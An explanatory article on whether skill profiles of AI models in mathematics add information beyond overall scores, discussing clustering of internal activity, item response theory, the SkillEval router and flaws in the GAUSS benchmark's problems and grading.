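Goudarzi and colleagues grouped problems using measurements from inside the models rather than human categories. They used eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, and 3,800 problems from five sources. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, and the researchers then fed the problem and solution back through the same model. For each part of the network, they recorded how active it was during the solution and how strongly the model's predictions depended on it. These numbers form a signature of the solution. A clustering program sorted the signatures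 into groups, separately for each model and source, without using the subject labels.

If the models organised mathematics by subject, most groups should contain mainly one subject. The table counts the groups in which more than 70% of the problems had the same subject label.

| Source | Subject labels | Groups | Groups with mainly one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 43 | 43 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 5 | 54 | 28 |
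| MathQA | 2 | 42 | 11 |
| NuminaMath | 5 | 46 | 1 |
| MATH | 6 | 40 | 0 |

GSM8K has only one subject label, so its groups match the subject automatically. On MATH and NuminaMath, the two sources of competition problems, the groups almost never matched the subject. When the researchers clustered the same solutions by their words instead of their signatures, the share of groups across all sources with mainly one subject was 82%, compared with 37% for signatures.

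Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 then reviewed five typical solutions from each group. They judged that at least four of the five shared a specific approach in 82% and 77% of the groups, respectively. For random mixtures of solutions from the same source, the figures were 6% and 11%. The groups were also tighter than random groupings of the same sizes, but that is weak evidence because a clustering program would produce some tight groups from almost any data.

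In the most direct test, the researchers asked the models to solve 50 problems by particular methods, using 130 prompts in total. They also reworded each problem twice. Depending on the model, requests for different methods produced solutions in different groups for 60% to 96% of the problems. Solutions to the reworded problems stayed in the original group 70% to 84% of the time for seven of the eight models, but only 48% of the time for Mistral-7B.

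Those two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a problem counts as shifted if any two of its requested methods land in different groups, and each problem has 2.6 such requests on average. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 28% of rewordings changed group. If every request had a 28% chance of moving a solution, regardless of the method, slightly more than half of the problems would count as shifted. The actual figure was 64%, so much of that model's result could come from wording. The evidence that the requested method matters is much stronger for Ministral-8B, where the same calculation gives about 40% and the actual figure was 94%.

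The study gives a good reason not to treat "geometry" or "algebra" as a single ability, at least in small open models. It is unknown whether this applies to the strongest models, which are much more capable. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on closed models such as GPT-5-thinking because they can't see the internal activity. Goudarzi and colleagues also didn't test whether approach predicts a model's successes and failures better than subject does. A model could use the same approach in algebra and geometry and still fail more often in geometry, perhaps because it sets up the equations wrongly. Sorting problems by approach could hide that weakness, which sorting by subject would reveal.

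Labels derived from a model's internal activity also make comparisons difficult, because another model may not have the same categories. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, fed the same mathematical solutions to Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and looked for the directions in which each model's internal activity varied most. In both models, one end of the main direction corresponded to symbolic calculus. The other end corresponded to conceptual arguments about discrete objects, such as graphs, in Llama, but to proofs about strategies in games in Qwen. Selecting training data along such directions improved both models more than selecting it by human-defined skills. But comparing the two models on a skill defined by Llama's activity would impose Llama's categories on Qwen.

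### What if two models solve the same problem differently?

A standard Q-matrix has one row per problem, so it lists the same skills for a problem whichever model solves it. That could be wrong when a problem can be solved in more than one way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected human solutions to 80 American competition problems and sorted them into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem.

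One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One solution needs careful casework. The solver counts separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another solution needs the idea of a one-to-one correspondence. The first eight cubes determine the ninth, so each tower matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260 of these. When Yang and colleagues asked models for several strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered the correspondence. GPT-5.4 started with all possible colourings and subtracted those that use too many cubes of one colour, a solution the coders classed with the casework.

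The four models in the study answered 95% to 100% of problems correctly when asked for a single solution to each, but differed far more when asked for as many strategies as possible.

| Model | Correct with one solution | Human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 46% |

The models also found 50 valid strategies that were not in the human collection. An expert who labelled the problems from the human solutions would have missed them.

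The differences in the table are partly due to chance, because each model made only one list per problem. Yang and colleagues repeated the request on 20 of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 28 human strategies to 36 on its second attempt. The lists show that models with nearly equal scores can have quite different methods available, but not which method each model would choose if asked for only one.

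Training can change the methods a model uses, so a skill label that fits one version's solutions may not fit the next version's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, counted the different approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B used 2.3 on average before reinforcement learning and 1.8 afterwards, while its pass@1 rose from 15% to 28%. However, a language model did the counting, and the boundary between approaches isn't sharp. When two people judged whether pairs of solutions used the same approach, they agreed on only 80% of pairs.

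A model with tools may also solve a problem without using the skill named in its label. The first section's problem about the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ might be labeled "modular arithmetic", but a model with Python can compute the answer in one line. If Heron 1 and Heron 2 both had Python and Heron 2 used it more readily, its five extra correct answers in modular arithmetic could have come from programming.

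An evaluator can require a particular method and give no credit for any other. That makes the problem's skill label more accurate, but someone then has to read the working, and a model that uses a better method loses marks.

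## Does a skill profile say more than the overall score?

A profile with scores for a hundred skills may add little information to the overall score. A model that is better at mathematics in general will tend to score higher under every skill label, and its lead will be larger under some labels than others even if it has no special strengths. To tell whether a profile adds anything, an evaluator first has to work out what scores overall ability alone would produce under each label.

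### How one ability produces unequal gaps

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, long used in educational testing, that predict success on a problem from the solver's ability and the problem's difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a solver of ability *θ* solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)).

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Evaluators estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which solvers solved which problems.

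Suppose that model A has an ability of 2 in both algebra and geometry, model B has an ability of 1 in both, and a test contains algebra problems of difficulty 0 and geometry problems of difficulty 1.5. Model A leads by 15 points in algebra and by 24.5 points in geometry. The geometry lead is larger because the difficulty of those problems lies between the two models' abilities, where a difference in ability has the most effect on the score. A reader of the profile would wrongly conclude that A is especially strong in geometry.

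Two common extensions of the formula can change the gap further. One gives each problem a discrimination, *a*, which sets how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones. The other adds a guessing rate, *c*, for solvers who don't know how to do the problem:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + exp(*a*(*b* − *θ*))).

| Problems | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, difficulty 0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 points |
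| Geometry, difficulty 1.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| The same geometry with discrimination 2 instead of 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |
| The same geometry as multiple choice with four options | 71.7% | 53.3% | 18.4 points |

The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of anywhere from 15 to 46 points, depending on the problems.

### Testing for a gap that ability doesn't explain

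Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, test problems for differential item functioning. A problem shows it if solvers from two groups have different chances of solving the problem despite equal overall ability. Exam boards use this test to find questions that are unfair to one group of candidates, such as a reading question that assumes knowledge of a particular sport.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the test to translated problems. They gave 102 open models the 250 school problems of MGSM in 11 languages and estimated each problem's difficulty separately in each language. Because a language can be harder overall, they put the difficulties on a common scale, using the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then looked for problems that were still harder or easier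 than in English. They found that difficulties were unstable because individual problems shifted in translation, not because of an effect of the language as a whole. A model's low score in Swahili, for example, may therefore come partly from problems that became harder in translation, as well as from weaker Swahili.

An evaluator who has only two models can't estimate difficulties well, but the Rasch model offers a shortcut. Among problems that exactly one of the two models solves, the odds that A is the one that solved it are

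exp(*θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ) to 1,

where *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ are the abilities of A and B. The problem's difficulty cancels out. In the example above, the odds are 2.7 to 1, so A should win 73% of the disagreements in both subjects. The gap is larger in geometry only because the models disagree on 53% of the geometry problems and on 32% of the algebra problems. If A won 90% of the disagreements in geometry, that would be a sign of a real strength there. The shortcut assumes that the problems in both subjects have the same discrimination and that models can't guess the answers.

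The two hypothetical Herons illustrate how much evidence this takes. Suppose Heron 2 solved every modular-arithmetic problem that Heron 1 did, so it won all five disagreements under that label. If it also won the only disagreement on the other 45 problems, its share of wins is 100% in both groups, and there is no sign of a special skill in modular arithmetic. If it instead won five of nine disagreements on the other problems, a special skill looks more plausible. Even then, Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a *p*-value of 0.22.

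### How much do models differ beyond overall ability?

The test would rarely find anything if models differed only in overall ability, and in some large datasets that is nearly the case. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) collected the answers of more than 5,000 open models to six benchmarks, of which only GSM8K is devoted to mathematics. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 79.3% of the variation.

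GSM8K had the weakest correlation with this factor, a loading of 0.771, compared with 0.966 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the variation in ability that the factor accounts for, which is 59% for GSM8K and 93% for WinoGrande. Some of the remaining 41% for GSM8K is noise, but the rest could reflect a mathematical ability that is partly separate from the general one.

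Other analyses support this. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, but noted that GSM8K and MMLU, a broad knowledge test that includes science and mathematics, were more closely related than that factor implied. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reanalysed the metabench data question by question, without first reducing each benchmark to a single ability, and found three factors. GSM8K questions dominated one, which the paper called quantitative reasoning. Because this factor matches a single benchmark so closely, it could also reflect that benchmark's format. GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer, while the other five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests.

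None of these studies shows whether algebra and geometry are separate abilities, because they treat mathematics as a single subject. They also include very weak and very strong models, which makes a single underlying factor look more important than it would among models of similar ability. Suppose a model's ability in each skill is its overall ability plus an independent skill-specific strength with a standard deviation of 0.5. If overall ability has a standard deviation of 2, any two skills correlate at 4/(4 + 0.25), or 0.94. Among models whose overall ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the skill-specific strengths vary as much as before. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* makes a similar point about models released years apart, which differ on almost any task.

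Many of the metabench models are also modified copies of one another. Kipnis and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the extreme case to analysing an exam taken by several batches of clones.

The pattern is weaker among frontier models but still present. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind its capability index, which uses a formula similar to those of item response theory. The main component accounts for about half of the variation. A second, borderline-significant component separates Claude models, which do better on tasks that involve operating software, from models that do better on vision tasks and FrontierMath's Tier 4. GPT-5 and o4-mini are both among the five least Claude-like models, so we can learn little from this component about how they differ.

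### Do stronger models solve everything that weaker ones do?

If models differed only in ability and chance played no part, a stronger model would solve every problem that a weaker one solves. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested this on 4,118 school questions that students had also answered. They measured how many of the questions solved by the weaker solver were also solved by the stronger one, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the stronger solver solved them all. Groups of students came close to 1. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 85.0% and 84.0% of the questions correctly, but their overlap was only 0.38 on this scale. Those figures imply that each model solved some questions that the other missed, amounting to 8% or 9% of the full set.

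This looks like evidence of different skills, but chance could produce it too. Two identical models that each had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly would disagree on about 25% of them, more than these two did. Running each model twice would help distinguish skill from chance. If two runs of GPT-4.1 mini overlapped much more than GPT-4.1 mini and Claude did, the two models would differ in what they can solve.

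The comparison with students is also uneven. Cui and colleagues sorted students into three groups by accuracy and counted a question as solved if more than half of a group's answers were right. This averages out individual students' slips, while the models' slips still count against them.

They also tested whether models that solve an advanced question can solve the simpler ones it builds on. They linked the questions using New York State's school standards, which place linear equations before quadratic ones, for example. Students had solved every prerequisite question for 72.7% of the questions they solved. The best model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had done so for only 48.2%, even though it was more accurate overall (92.5% against 79.6%). Slips probably explain part of this as well. A question has 16 prerequisites on average, so a model that fails 3% of easy questions at random would miss at least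 one prerequisite 39% of the time. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that a model that can solve the hard problems in a skill can also solve the easy ones.

### Why separate abilities need fixed labels

A multidimensional model estimates several abilities at once. It replaces the single *θ* with a list of numbers, one per dimension, and gives each problem a weight on each dimension. The weighted sum of these numbers replaces ability in the formula. However, many different sets of abilities fit the same answers equally well.

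If a model has ability 2 in algebra and 1 in geometry, an analyst could instead describe it by its total, 3, and its lean towards algebra, 1. An algebra problem with weights of 1 on algebra and 0 on geometry then has weights of ½ on the total and ½ on the lean, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Converting every problem's weights this way leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst therefore can't tell from the answers whether the dimensions are "algebra and geometry" or "overall ability and a preference for algebra", and fitting the statistical model twice may return a different version each time.

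Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) show in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that any invertible mixing of the dimensions leaves the fit unchanged. They remove this ambiguity by choosing anchor benchmarks and requiring each to measure a single dimension. If one benchmark is allowed to depend only on dimension 1 and another only on dimension 2, mixing the two dimensions would violate those requirements.

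A Q-matrix similarly ties the dimensions to the labels, using a 0 wherever a skill is not allowed to affect a problem. Cognitive diagnosis models are statistical models that use a Q-matrix to estimate a solver's skills. Some classical versions treat each skill as either mastered or not and require every listed skill for a correct answer, while newer ones estimate degrees of mastery. The Q-matrix makes the estimates repeatable, but they can still be wrong. If an evaluator swapped the labels "algebra" and "geometry", the estimates would be just as repeatable but would have the wrong names.

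### How SkillEval estimates a profile

SkillEval, the system whose labels the previous section described, is the largest test so far of whether such profiles add anything. Arda and colleagues used the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 problems from five benchmarks: MATH, BBH (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about stories) and IFEval (following instructions). They estimated each model's mastery of 100 skills with the equation

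*P*(model *i* solves problem *j*) = σ(*f*(*α*ⱼ(**θ**ᵢ − **d**ⱼ) ⊙ **q**ⱼ)).

Here **θ**ᵢ lists the model's mastery of each skill, from 0 to 1, and **d**ⱼ lists how much of each skill the problem demands. The problem's discrimination, *α*ⱼ, scales the difference between them. The list **q**ⱼ is the problem's row in the Q-matrix, and ⊙ multiplies it by the scaled differences entry by entry, which leaves a zero for every skill the problem doesn't use. A small neural network, *f*, combines the remaining entries, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns the result into a probability. The network's weights can't be negative, so greater mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success.

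The network can also learn how skills combine. On one BBH problem about people trading books, models that had mastered both listed skills succeeded 74% of the time, while those that had mastered only one succeeded 22% or 33% of the time, depending on which skill it was. On one IFEval problem, mastering a single skill was enough.

SkillEval estimates each problem's difficulty and discrimination from its wording, so it can make predictions for new problems. Arda and colleagues fitted it on 7,618 problems and kept 1,905 for testing.

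Most of the models are weak by current standards. The one with the highest accuracy on the training problems was calme-3.2-instruct-78b, an open model with 78 billion parameters. It solved 61.6% of the test problems but only 37.5% of those from MATH, a benchmark OpenAI already considered too easy for its best models in 2024. The results may not carry over to frontier reasoning models, whose few remaining failures may have different causes.

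### Do the profiles contain more than overall ability?

SkillEval's profiles are stable across training runs. When Arda and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For IRTNet, a multidimensional model without a Q-matrix, the correlation was about zero, and it rose to between 0.10 and 0.43 when they rotated one run's dimensions to match another's. Stability doesn't show that the skills are distinct, however, because a profile that repeated the overall score in all 100 columns would also be stable.

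Within each model, mastery estimates for the skills correlated with accuracy on those skills in the test problems, at 0.73 on average across models. This correlation could be high simply because some skills are harder for every model.

Arda and colleagues therefore ran a stricter check. For each of the 41 skills with at least ten test problems, they compared mastery and test accuracy across models after removing the part of each that the models' other scores could predict. The resulting partial correlation is positive if models with higher mastery of a skill than their other scores predict also do better than predicted on that skill's test problems. As a control, they shuffled the skill labels of test problems within each benchmark and repeated the calculation.

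| Scores held fixed | Partial correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The first row shows that the profiles contain information beyond overall ability, but most of the correlation remains when the labels are shuffled within benchmarks, because this shuffling preserves differences between benchmarks. A model that is unusually good at MATH for its overall score will tend to have high mastery of the mathematical skills, and it will also do well on almost any set of MATH problems.

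The second row shows the result with that effect removed. The correlation falls to 0.135, but shuffling now reduces it to about zero, so the labels contain some information that the benchmark scores lack.

In the third row, almost nothing is left. The subtasks are the benchmarks' own categories, so an evaluator could have obtained nearly the same information by reporting a score for each one. This overlap is not surprising, because GPT-4o mini's prompt for labeling each problem included the subtask's name. But subtask scores are themselves a kind of skill profile, so the result is evidence against the value of the new labels, not against the existence of differences in skill.

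Noise lowers all three correlations. On ten problems, a model with a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 16 points. If models' true differences in a skill, beyond what their benchmark scores predict, were typically 5 points, even a perfect profile would correlate with measured accuracy at only about 0.30. The 0.135 in the second row could reflect a moderately accurate measurement of small differences. Dividing by 0.30 to correct for the noise would raise the 0.021 in the third row only to about 0.07.

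### Can a profile predict which problems a model will solve?

Another way to test a profile is to use it to predict whether individual answers are correct. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

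When the problems were familiar but some models' answers to them were missing, SkillEval's AUC was 0.817. An item response model with one ability per AI model reached 0.862. This model had an advantage because it estimated each problem's difficulty from the answers instead of the wording. In this test, knowing each problem's difficulty improved predictions more than having 100 skills instead of one.

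A second experiment measured how much a model's own profile improves predictions. Arda and colleagues used SkillEval to predict which test problems 200 new models would solve. With no information about a model, SkillEval used the same average profile for all 200 and had an AUC of 0.682. When it was given each model's answers to all 7,618 training problems, the AUC rose only to 0.693. The answers helped more in predicting benchmark scores, cutting the average error from 9.5 points to 4.2. The profiles therefore improved predictions of how well a model would do on each benchmark, but added little to predictions of which problems it would solve.

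*Beyond Scores* estimates 35 mathematical skills for 41 models. Its main validity check correlates each skill estimate with accuracy on the problems labeled with that skill. All of these correlations could be high even if the models differed only in overall ability, so the evidence that skill profiles add information beyond the overall score is weaker than it first appears.

*Beyond Scores* also reports an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 on new problems from the same benchmark, compared with 0.50 for overall accuracy. Overall accuracy gives a model the same chance of solving every new problem, so it can't rank the problems and must score 0.50. The skill labels may have helped mainly by showing which problems are hard for all models. A better baseline would combine a model's overall ability with the average difficulty of each skill.

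### Do small models succeed where the strongest fails?

Arda and colleagues give another reason to look beyond a single ranking. On 723 of the 1,905 test problems (38%), at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters solved a problem that the strongest model did not. They call these cases "weak-beats-strong" inversions and find them in every benchmark.

The strongest model failed only about 732 problems, and nearly all of these were inversions, meaning that at least one small model solved them. All of its failures outside MATH were inversions, as were 156 of its 165 failures on MATH.

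Chance can explain a result like this when there are thousands of candidates. If each of *n* models independently has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 small models each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is more than 99.9%. Related models often make the same mistakes, so 1,000 of them may behave like far fewer independent ones. If they behaved like 100, the chance would be 63% at 1% each and 99% at 5% each. Success is even easier on multiple-choice tests because models can guess. On GPQA, which has four options per question, at least one of 20 independent guessers would answer a given question correctly 99.7% of the time.

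These results can occur even if no small model has a special skill. Suppose models differ only in overall ability, and a strong model of ability 2 and 1,000 small models of ability 0 all attempt a problem of difficulty 4. The strong model has a 12% chance of solving it and each small model has a 2% chance, but if their attempts are independent, at least one small model will almost certainly succeed. The 38% therefore measures mainly how often the strongest model fails. To find real specialists, an evaluator would have to identify the small models that succeeded where the strongest model failed, and check whether they also beat it on new problems that need the same skill.

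### Does choosing a model by skill raise accuracy?

Routing, or choosing a model for each question, provides that kind of check because the router has to choose before it sees any answers to the question. For each test problem, Arda and colleagues had SkillEval pick the model with the highest predicted chance of solving it. Accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model, a gain of 78 problems. Three separate trainings averaged 65.5%, so the gain did not depend on one lucky run. The choice of test problems is also unlikely to explain a gain this large.

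The benefit in mathematics is less clear. The table compares SkillEval with two simpler rules that each use one model for every problem. One picks the model with the highest training accuracy, and the other picks the one with the highest ability in a single-ability item response model.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Highest accuracy | Highest single ability | SkillEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
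| BBH | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| GPQA | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| MuSR | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| IFEval | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| All | 1,905 | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.7% |

On MATH, SkillEval solved about 44 more problems than the model with the highest overall accuracy but only three more than the model with the highest single ability. A difference of three is too small to show that choosing by skill helped within mathematics. Most of the improvement came from avoiding a model that was good at other things but weak at MATH.

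A much simpler rule, using the second model on MATH and the first on everything else, would have solved 63.7% of the test problems and produced about half of the total gain. This estimate is slightly high because the rule was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that much of what the router uses is information about which benchmark a question comes from.

Profiles also save money. When Arda and colleagues set the router to choose the cheapest model with at least an 80% predicted chance of success, it nearly matched the strongest model's accuracy at 25% of the computing cost. Profiles also reduce the number of questions needed to test a new model. By choosing each question based on the previous answers, SkillEval estimated benchmark scores as accurately with 20 questions as with 100 chosen at random.

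### Do profiles detect a known difference?

Arda and colleagues also compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. This training should improve some skills much more than others, and a useful profile should show that difference. Average mastery rose by more than 0.01 for 38 of the 100 skills and fell by more than 0.01 for 36. After a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, 14 differences were significant. Eleven were gains, mostly in following instructions, and three were losses of at most 0.06.

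The profiles passed this test, but it was easy because a plain comparison of IFEval scores would probably have shown the gain too. Skills found mainly in IFEval improved by an average of 0.126. For most model families, the average change in skills found mainly in MATH was close to zero or slightly negative, so the comparison doesn't show whether SkillEval could detect a change confined to one area of mathematics.

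The profiles also transferred unevenly to new kinds of tests. Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval without any answers from MuSR or IFEval and then used it to choose models for both. On MuSR it matched the strongest model, at 47%. On IFEval it scored 41%, slightly worse than choosing models at random and far below the strongest model's 73%, partly because 14 of IFEval's 62 skills did not appear in any of the remaining training problems.

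Profiles may transfer better if they record how much of each ability a problem demands, not just whether it needs that ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates the demands of individual problems in 63 tasks with 18 rubrics and builds ability profiles of 15 models on the same scales. The paper reports that these profiles can predict performance on new problems, including problems from outside the set used to build them.

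## What did the skill comparison of GPT-5-thinking and o4-mini-high find?

GAUSS (General Assessment of Underlying Structured Skills in Mathematics) is a small benchmark that sorts problems by skill instead of by subject. Zhang and colleagues released it in September 2025 because a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked a theorem, miscalculated or missed the key idea. They also wanted problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH and less likely to be in training data. They used GAUSS to profile GPT-5-thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, and to describe how it differed from o4-mini-high.

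The comparison reported measurable improvements from o4-mini-high to GPT-5-thinking in four areas: knowing how a mathematical subject is organised, evaluating arguments, checking plausibility and reading advanced material. One version of the list adds writing proofs. The comparison described the gains in most other areas as marginal, and GPT-5-thinking itself as weak at understanding theorems, computation, problem-solving strategies and generalisation.

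### Twelve skills and 40 problems

GAUSS divides its twelve skills into three domains. The first three rows of the table belong to knowledge and understanding, the next three to problem solving and communication, and the last six to learning, meta-skills and creativity. The middle column shows how many problems GPT-5-thinking passed in each sub-skill.

| Skill | Problems passed, by sub-skill | Score |
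|---|---|---|
| Memory | Organisation of subjects 2/2, key statements 0/2 | 50% |
| Understanding of theories | Understanding theorems 0/1, applying results 0/1 | 0% |
| Computation | Calculation 0/1, symbolic manipulation 0/1 | 0% |
| Problem solving | Interpreting problems 1/2, applying strategies 0/4 | 25% |
| Logical reasoning | Constructing proofs 0/1, evaluating arguments 2/2 | 50% |
| Writing | Structured proofs 1/1, explaining to different audiences 0/1 | 50% |
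| Learning | Reading advanced material 2/2, self-directed learning 0/1 | 50% |
| Intuition | Geometry 0/1, plausibility checks 1/1, estimation 0/1, aesthetic judgement 2/2 | 50% |
| Meta-skills | Abstract thinking 1/3, transferring methods 2/2 | 67% |
| Modelling | Translating real-world problems 0/1 | 0% |
| Generalisation | Identifying patterns 0/1, unifying theories 1/3 | 17% |
| Creativity | Posing problems 1/1, inventing methods 1/1, lateral thinking 0/1 | 67% |

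GPT-5-thinking passed 17 of the 40 problems. The score for each skill is the average of its sub-skill scores, regardless of how many problems each sub-skill contains. In problem solving, for example, the model scored 50% on interpretation and 0% on strategies, so its skill score is 25%, although it passed only one of the six problems (17%). Sixteen of the 26 sub-skills have a single problem, so their scores can only be 0% or 100%.

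### How did the researchers choose and grade the problems?

Each sub-skill has a short design principle. A plausibility problem, for instance, should be hard to settle by direct calculation but easy to judge with a shortcut, such as trying an extreme case. Team members proposed problems from contests, textbooks, online forums and their own research.

Graders compared each response with a reference solution and awarded marks under a rubric, usually worth one to four points. A response passed only if it earned full marks, so the scores don't reflect a lot of partial success. For example, GPT-5-thinking earned two of the three marks for its model of how the sex ratio of sea lampreys affects an ecosystem, but its modelling score is 0%. Averaging the marks instead would raise its scores from 0% to 67% for modelling, 67% for self-directed learning, 58% for key statements and 33% for strategies.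 Its scores for computation and for understanding theories would stay at 0%.

The strategy problems also show how much the result depends on grading proofs. GPT-5-thinking gave the correct final answer to three of the four, which would have earned it 75% on a final-answer test, but it lost marks for gaps in its arguments.

The graders were not consistently strict. One problem, filed under transferring methods, was to find a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that fills part, but never all, of every interval. The graders gave full marks to a GPT-5-thinking response that proposed the points where a certain continuous function is positive. That can't work, because a continuous function that is positive at one point is also positive throughout a small interval around it, so the set would fill that interval.

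Another response, classified under abstract thinking, had to prove that an equation characterises subtraction. It omitted the key steps, calling them routine, and one of its lines implies that adding *x* to *y* always gives *y*. It also received full marks, and the reference solution reads "Same as GPT". Failing both responses would have lowered the meta-skills score from 67% to 25%.

### What do three of the problems test?

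The only calculation problem asks for an exact formula for the integral

∫₀¹ log(1 + *x*^(2+√3))/(1 + *x*) d*x*.

The answer is π²(1 − √3)/12 + log 2 × log(1 + √3), or about 0.0946. GPT-5-thinking gave the correct decimal value but a wrong formula, which works out to about −0.67. The integral can't be negative, because the expression inside it never is. The model could have caught its mistake by comparing its two results. That is a plausibility check, a sub-skill in which it scored 100%. To find the formula, the solver also has to discover or remember an unusual identity, as well as calculate carefully.

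One of the two problems on evaluating arguments presents a false proof that all perfect numbers are even. A perfect number's divisors, including the number itself, add up to twice the number. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The proof relies on the unstated and false assumption that every divisor of a perfect number is also perfect. GPT-5-thinking found this error, which takes some number theory as well as logic. But the prompt had described the argument as more advanced than "your usual fake proof that 0=1", which revealed that it contained an error. The argument in the other problem is also false, so the two problems don't test whether a model can recognise a valid proof. Both arguments came from public forums, so a model could have already seen discussions of the errors.

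A third problem is meant to test decomposition, or splitting a problem into parts. Five numbers are each at least −1 and add up to 5, and the solver must find the smallest and largest values of

(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)(*d* + *e*)(*e* + *a*).

GPT-5-thinking found the minimum, −512, by considering separately the cases with one and three negative factors. For the maximum, it assumed that all five factors had to be positive and answered 32. It missed the case with two negative factors, whose product is positive, so it did not find the true maximum of 288. The model used the intended strategy for half of the problem, but Zhang and colleagues' summary of this sub-skill is harsher: "Strategy selection/translation to steps is missing."

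### Are the problems sound?

The score of 0% for symbolic manipulation comes from a problem that has no solution as printed. It asks the model to rewrite

16Σ*x*⁴ − 20Σ*x*³(*y* + *z*) + 9Σ*y*²*z*² + 25Σ*x*²*yz*

as a sum of three terms, each multiplied by (*x* − *y*)², (*y* − *z*)² or (*z* − *x*)². Any sum of that form is zero when *x*, *y* and *z* all equal 1. The printed expression is 48 − 120 + 27 + 75 = 30, so no such rewriting exists. The 25 is probably a misprint for 15, which would make the problem solvable. The reference solution is also wrong. When *x* is 1 and the other two are 0, it gives 4.5, while the original expression gives 16. GPT-5-thinking still deserved to lose the mark, because it claimed to have found a rewriting, but the problem doesn't measure what its label suggests.

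The reading problems have a different fault in that they test specialised knowledge more than reading. Each prompt tells the model that it is reading a certain research paper and names a concept from it, but includes none of the paper's text, so the model has to remember the concept or look it up. The reference solutions also repeat GPT-5-thinking's answers almost word for word. An expert may have checked and adopted those answers, and Jiaxin Zhang, who proposed both problems, wrote one of the two papers. But if the graders also used these solutions to mark o4-mini-high, they were comparing its answers with GPT-5-thinking's.

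The problems under key statements, understanding theorems, reading and self-directed learning all concern Schramm–Loewner evolution, a theory of random curves, or closely related ideas, so these sub-skills also depend on a single research topic. In two of the problems, GPT-5-thinking wrongly stated that the same two mathematical operations can be done in either order with no correction. The profile records this mistake once as a failure of memory and once as a failure to understand a theorem.

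Zhang and colleagues say they chose sources that were unlikely to be in training data, but some of the problems had been public for years. Problem 2 from the 1977 International Mathematical Olympiad appears twice, once under aesthetic judgement and once under inventing methods. GPT-5-thinking passed both times. The second task required two solutions, but passing it is weak evidence that the model can invent methods, because the problem had been in print for almost half a century.

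### Do the scores show real strengths and weaknesses?

There would be too few problems to support most of the skill profile even if every problem and grade were sound. The table gives exact 95% intervals, treating the problems as a random sample of their kind.

| Result | Published score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the only problem | 0% | 0% to 97.5% |
| Passed the only problem | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
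| Passed both problems | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| Failed all four problems | 0% | 0% to 60% |

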